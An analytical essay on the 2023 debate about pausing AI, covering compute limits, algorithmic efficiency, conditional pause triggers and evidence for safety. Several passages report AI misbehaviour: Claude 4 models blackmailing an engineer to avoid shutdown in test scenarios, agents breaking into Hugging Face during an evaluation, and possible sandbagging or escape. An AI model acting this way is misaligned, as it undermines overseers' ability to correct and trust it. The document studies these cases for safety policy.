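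The recombinant DNA case is close to what Manheim wanted. As AI Impacts describes it, scientists replaced the total ban with strict guidelines after the 1975 Asilomar conference and later relaxed some of them, though the rules remain stricter than before the ban. Several of the lasting bans also required countries to give up fairly little. Countries that stopped testing nuclear weapons above ground, for example, could still test them underground. Germany's decision to give up nuclear power is a better precedent for Barnett because nuclear power was valuable, but Germany could get electricity from other sources. A country that gave up advanced AI might have no substitute.

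Barnett expected governments to extend a temporary AI ban by default. Developers would struggle to prove that a new system was safe, and people worried about their jobs might want to keep the ban. Because of overhang, governments would also expect a bigger jump in AI capabilities the longer they waited to lift the ban, so they might repeatedly choose to extend it.

Barnett agreed that a long pause would give people more time for safety research and policy, but he expected each additional year to help less while the downsides grew. He pointed out that governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, even though a country gains much less from being one than it would from breaking an AI ban. He also expected training to become cheaper. He put the cost of 10^24 operations at about $1 million in 2023 and noted that the price of computing has historically halved every two to three years. At that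 rate, even if a ban on hardware raised prices elevenfold, falling prices would cancel the increase within about ten years. He concluded that keeping a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, whose effects on politics and culture might outlast the ban.

Barnett also counted the wealth and medical cures that people alive today would miss. He mentioned that humanity might never build advanced AI, but didn't find this particularly plausible.

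Barnett thought a delay of more than ten years was fairly likely, putting the chance at 10–50%. The most frightening consequence he described, a police state, would become necessary only if the pause lasted several decades. Stein-Perlman objected in the comments that people and governments would almost certainly abandon a pause rather than accept totalitarianism to keep it. Barnett replied that about a quarter of the world's population already lives under closed autocracies. That makes totalitarian government more plausible in general, but it does not show that countries would accept it to keep a pause.

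Alexander thought that without AI there was at least a 50% chance that humanity would be dead or in severe decline within 100 years, most likely because of engineered diseases. Spread evenly over the century, a 50% risk is about 7% over ten years and 19% over thirty. If safe AI would remove these other dangers, a ten-year delay would be worth it only if it cut the AI risk from Alexander's estimate of 20% to about 14% or less. A thirty-year delay would have to cut it to about 1.5% or less. Thirty years was also the longest delay he could produce in an online forecasting tool, where severely restricting everyone's computing power moved the predicted singularity from 2040 to 2070.

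This calculation overstates the case against long delays, because Alexander expected the other dangers to take generations to become critical and his 50% includes societies that decline without dying out. The calculation still helps explain why he was more comfortable with short, carefully designed pauses.

### Bensinger's case for decades

Bensinger wanted a long pause anyway. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* he argued that researchers have little idea how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, and will have very little time to find out once it exists. He said they need time beforehand to build the field and develop kinds of AI that are easier to understand. He considered a global, enforced pause of several decades a workable path to survival, but did not think the same of trying to solve alignment with current methods under extreme time pressure.

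This is why overhang bothered him so little. He thought that if smarter-than-human AI was three years away, nobody would solve alignment in time, whether progress was smooth or sudden. He therefore also supported short pauses. Even a six-month pause would give people more time to persuade governments to act, and it might make a more ambitious pause easier to propose.

Manheim answered with a hypothetical example in which researchers might have a 50% chance of controlling AI if they got three uninterrupted years, but only a 10% chance if they got a two-year pause followed by 18 months of rapid progress. The pause would add six months but lower the chance of success by 40 percentage points. He also doubted that the extra six months would help much politically, because governments without plans already in place take years to react and would see less new evidence of danger while progress was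 halted.

On Manheim's figures, a short pause is worth trying only if it often leads to something better. Even if a lasting international regime raised the chance of success to 90%, the pause would need a 50% chance of producing one to break even. But someone who thinks success is almost impossible without a long pause has very little to lose by trying a short one. Manheim and Bensinger could therefore agree completely about overhang and still disagree about a six-month pause. Manheim added that they agreed if Bensinger meant an indefinite moratorium on larger models.

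### Why a fixed limit gets weaker

A limit on training compute becomes less effective over time because researchers learn to get the same capability from less compute. Bensinger accepted this and wanted to keep the option of later banning new systems, even ones no larger than GPT-4. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), an efficiency gain of about 2.7-fold a year.

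Newer estimates of algorithmic progress tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses a single scale to compare models tested on different benchmarks, finds faster gains than earlier work but describes them as broadly consistent with it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates a severalfold gain each year, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that changing some statistical assumptions could alter certain estimates almost tenfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure.

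Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, the largest unmonitored cluster would at first need about five years to train a model at the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations. The table gives the time it would need to train an equally capable model as methods improved at these rates.

| Years after the start | 2.7-fold gain a year | 10-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
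| 1 | 22 months | 6 months | 30 days |
| 2 | 8 months | 18 days | 12 hours |
| 5 | 13 days | 26 minutes | 0.2 seconds |

The 0.2-second figure is absurd, because a 60-fold gain plainly could not continue for five years. The 60-fold estimate also measures how quickly later developers match an ability that someone has already achieved, which may be easier than reaching a new one. But even the 2.7-fold annual rate would greatly weaken the compute limit. After five years, a legal run of 10^24 operations would produce a model that would have needed about 1.4×10^26 when the treaty began, or seven times GPT-4's training compute.

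To keep the rule equally strict, regulators would have to lower the compute limit every year. *The Closing Window* (2026) makes this point and adds that small, unmonitored clusters would eventually be enough to train dangerous models. If a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governments could no longer rely on controlling compute. Stein-Perlman's suggested limit would instead double every year. If efficiency also rose 2.7-fold a year, the abilities of legal models could grow as if compute were rising 5.4-fold a year. That might suit regulators who want to release an overhang gradually, but it would not hold AI at a fixed level.

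A moratorium might slow the erosion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the measured efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more in larger training runs. If such gains depend on scale, stopping large runs would also hold back efficiency. But Epoch AI suggests that much of the recent progress may come from better data, which people could keep improving during a halt. Barnett thought that stopping research on methods would require unprecedented global monitoring and suppress what people ordinarily regard as free speech.

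### What Manheim changed his mind about

By the end of the week, Barnett had mostly convinced Manheim that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, longer than Manheim had expected. Barnett had presented this delay as a warning, but Manheim saw it as good news about what regulation could achieve. A fixed compute limit probably would not delay advanced AI that long. If methods improve 2.7-fold a year, the limit would be about 20,000 times weaker after ten years, so regulators would have to keep tightening it or restrict research as well.

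Manheim now thought a naive fixed-period pause was more likely than he had before, and he agreed with Barnett rather than Bensinger about how bad one might be. But Barnett said he was quite uncertain about the costs and benefits of short pauses, and his post was mainly about long ones.

Manheim argued that a treaty would not remain in force after everyone agreed it was irrelevant. He saw "essentially no way" for countries to get stuck with a ban when they all wanted to build AI that would benefit everyone. This is a good answer to the fear of a ban that nobody wants, but it does not cover cases like German nuclear power, where supporters of the phase-out still thought it was necessary and had enough political power to keep it.

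In the comments on Barnett's post, Manheim said he wanted restrictions to continue forever on any type of system that was not "pretty rigorously provably safe". Barnett doubted that developers could prove safety in a strict sense within decades. If Barnett is right, Manheim's moratorium could continue indefinitely without anyone agreeing that it had become irrelevant.

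## Deciding when to stop and when it is safe to resume

Whether Manheim's moratorium ever ends depends on the standard for showing that a system is safe. Governments face a similar problem at the start, when they must decide which systems are dangerous enough to stop.

### Stopping now or closer to the danger

In the debate, Stein-Perlman judged a slowdown partly by how long it would delay the first "critical" systems, roughly those that could cause an existential catastrophe if their goals were wrong. He also considered how much time it would add just before those systems arrived, how careful the labs building them would be, and whether labs would become more willing to coordinate. He especially valued extra time in the period just before critical systems, which he called crunch time, because he expected alignment research to be much more productive then.

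| Slowdown | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| One careful lab slows now | Bad | It falls behind, and less careful labs build the critical systems |
| All leading labs slow now | Bad | They use up a lead they will need later |
| The United States alone declares a moratorium now | Bad | Progress speeds up afterwards, and more of the leading labs are abroad |
| All leading labs slow during crunch time | Great | It adds time when time is most useful |
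| Strong global treaty | Great | It stops unsafe work everywhere, unless it collapses |

Readers asked how anyone would know that crunch time had begun, and one reader thought it had already begun. Stein-Perlman expected to see it coming about a year ahead because models would by then have nearly dangerous abilities, but he did not list the signs.

A year is too short to negotiate a treaty. Manheim pointed out that nuclear arms talks between just two countries take years to start and another three or four to finish. He thought obvious danger would speed things up, as Covid did for vaccines, but governments that waited for it would probably still be late. Bensinger, who wanted decades for technical preparation, also thought governments should act at once.

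Without a treaty, a late pause must end before rivals catch up. If China were two years behind, as in an example in *Pause For Thought*, the West could pause for just under two years. On Raschka's estimate of the public gap, it could pause for about three months.

### Conditional pauses

Under the anonymous lab researcher's plan, governments would write the rules immediately, but developers could keep building more capable models until one reached a set level of danger on standard tests.

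The researcher's main example came from ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR, which was measuring whether models could copy themselves and survive without human help. A developer might have to stop once its model could do 80% of the necessary subtasks with 80% reliability. A simpler rule was to stop when a model passed ten of the group's twelve tasks. Such triggers leave some margin, because a model that must complete ten subtasks in a row, with an 80% chance at each, finishes all ten only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). It would do better if it could retry.

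The researcher expected this plan to win much wider support than a ban on everything above GPT-4. Most people agree that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and no company would have to stop anything it was already doing. Researchers would also have stronger models to study during the pause. The pause might also last longer, because clearer evidence of danger would make people more willing to keep it.

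Events in 2026 partly support the prediction about evidence. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a forum post written after the break-in, says that a pause or slowdown is pretty likely and that researchers are much less optimistic than before. But its writer, who had favoured a pause, had become more wary of one, and the main AI powers have not yet agreed to halt anything.

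The main objection to a conditional pause is that the tests may miss the danger. A model might escape during training or testing, before anyone had rated it, or it might "sandbag", deliberately doing badly to seem harmless. The researcher thought even a human in the model's position would probably fail to do either, and called the chance of a model succeeding before it passed ten of the twelve tasks "negligible".

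The Hugging Face agents did their damage during an evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. The researcher's prediction may still be right, because these agents were far more capable than any 2023 model, and the ten-task trigger would almost certainly have halted development long before then. But the break-in is a good reason to set triggers early, while a model that misbehaves in a test can do little harm.

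One commenter worried that a halt after a failed test might come too late, since better training methods could soon bring other developers to the same level. A large safety margin would help, but tests with such a margin perhaps should have triggered a pause already. The researcher answered that this problem affects unconditional pauses too, and proposed continuing to test the strongest models during the pause and withdrawing any that became dangerous as people improved them. This plan would rule out publishing models for download, because nobody can recall the copies. Companies already publish models that are close behind the best closed ones, which has removed much of that safeguard.

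People must also be able to tell when a trigger has been reached. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a threshold for early warning of the dangers of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. METR published the review in November, almost four months later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also records that the company had updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous report. If a treaty had used a trigger like this, its members could have spent the autumn arguing about whether a halt should have started in July.

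In a related exchange in the comments, Manheim told the lab researcher that he did not think anyone could write a clear criterion for when the risk of doom is too high, so he wanted to ban all very large models until regulators could evaluate them. The researcher replied that "more powerful than GPT-4" was itself such a criterion, and a crude one. That is right, but officials can check a limit on training compute before a run begins, whereas they can test a model's abilities only after it has been trained. The researcher thought evaluation had to come after training, while Manheim wanted some of it beforehand, which is safer if a model can do harm inside the lab that built it.

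### Whether a pause would slow safety research

Belrose expected a moratorium to damage AI safety research. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues that researchers make progress by noticing when a model misbehaves, changing something and checking the result. A pause would restrict them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought companies could already align pretty well.

As evidence, she pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Alignment researchers had no general system to experiment on, so they mostly wrote theory, which she thought achieved very little and may have spread misleading ideas. The work she criticized included Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Daniel Filan objected in the comments that Bostrom had got some things right and had described something like the direction of modern alignment research.

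Belrose also thought alignment work was almost inseparable from work that makes models more capable. Governments running a pause would therefore want to approve safety research in advance, and she expected this requirement to slow the research as much as American drug regulation slows medicine. Her concern applies to Manheim's plan too, because somebody would have to decide which safety projects were too dangerous to allow.

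In 2023 Belrose could point to developers' success in turning language models into helpful assistants. Developers had people rate the models' answers, then trained the models to produce the kinds that people preferred. She argued that this method should also work on a model's motives, because training adjusts the network's internal connections directly, which parents cannot do to a child's brain. A secret plan to kill people would not help a model earn good ratings, so she thought training would almost surely weaken it.

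Rafael Harth, Steven Byrnes and others replied that such training might instead produce AI that is pleasant to the people who control it while pursuing different goals. Another commenter argued that tests reward planning and gathering knowledge, which could lead a model to value power. Researchers could not tell by looking inside a model whether it would behave well everywhere or only in situations like its training. Belrose agreed that the question was whether good behaviour would carry over to new situations, but she thought the evidence from language models strongly suggested that it would.

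The Claude 4 models, which Anthropic released in 2025, did worse than that: in fictional scenarios, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace this mainly to gaps in safety training, nearly all of which was ordinary chat and did not carry over to situations where the model acted on its own with software tools. They think the model then fell back on what it had learned about AI from the text it was first trained on, including science fiction. Belrose's critics were right that good behaviour in chat was a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere, though on this account training had not left in place the secret plan they feared.

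The researchers then tried to fix the problem by giving Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training. In test scenarios, they measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The amounts are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Amount | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
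| Similar examples, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples with reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice worked as well as the best alternative with about one twenty-eighth of the text, even though it did not resemble the test, since a user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. The model trained this way also did better in a broader automated audit. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

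This work supports Belrose's view that researchers need fairly advanced models, since a model that could only chat would not have revealed the problem. But the researchers did not need the newest models. Kutasov and colleagues mostly used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail test and so could not have learned about it. Anthropic applied the resulting methods to later models. Researchers could still do useful work during a pause that left existing models available, but they could not check whether their methods worked on more capable systems. Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence on that question.

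### What would justify resuming

During the debate week, Manheim was very surprised to meet people who disputed that AI might be unsafe. Their main reason was that they expected systems to be "aligned by default" without any enforced safety measures. But Belrose convinced him that the two sides differed mostly in their predictions rather than their values, which he found heartening. He thought most pessimists would accept evidence that a specific system was safe, and that people who kept an open mind would eventually agree.

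Manheim was probably too hopeful about how much evidence on alignment could settle. Belrose also opposed a pause because she thought a global one unlikely and its enforcement dangerous, so that evidence alone might not have changed her mind. The lab researcher would have kept the same view of pausing even after becoming much more optimistic or pessimistic about alignment, because that view depended on whether a pause would improve the outcome. Both views rest on predictions largely about governments and companies, which experiments on models cannot settle. Manheim himself told the researcher that deciding how much risk is too much involves value judgements.

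The evidence for safety by default is mixed so far. The Claude 4 models' blackmail shows that a developer's ordinary safety training can fail badly in new settings. But Anthropic then greatly reduced the problem without a regulator forcing it to, which an optimist could fairly count as evidence for safety by default.

A regulator could use *Teaching Claude Why* to decide what evidence to demand. Results on unfamiliar tests are much stronger evidence than results on tests that the developer trained for, which count for little. The regulator would also need to inspect more than the last stage of training, because *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behavior they had been trained on beforehand.

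Passing unfamiliar tests would still leave a lot of uncertainty. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent scenarios, a regulator can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 0.3% of similar scenarios. That could still mean almost 3,000 failures in a million scenarios, and the estimate does not cover other kinds of scenario or a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their audits cannot rule out scenarios in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action.

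METR has come closer to judging whether particular models are safe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A regulator could reasonably rely on this judgment to leave those models in service, but it would be a poor reason to approve a much more capable model, which would lack the limitations on which the judgment was mainly based.

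The reviewers also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. They worked only from its internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR saw much more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A national regulator could demand such material and keep it confidential. That would be harder for the international body Manheim wanted, because its inspectors might come from countries with competing AI companies.

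Alexander expected regulators to be too cautious, as he thinks American drug and nuclear regulators are, which would make AI progress slow but safe. He acknowledged that this could fail if an AI deceived its regulators or was dangerous even in a test environment. In *We're Not Ready*, published a month after the debate, Holden Karnofsky (2023) proposed a more manageable test than proving AI safe in general. A pause would end when it was clear how to advance by some amount with negligible risk of catastrophe, and a new pause would begin before the risk rose above that level. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought this sequence could plausibly need to last decades. Under his test, METR's finding of low risk would not justify a large step beyond the July models, because the reviewers doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk.
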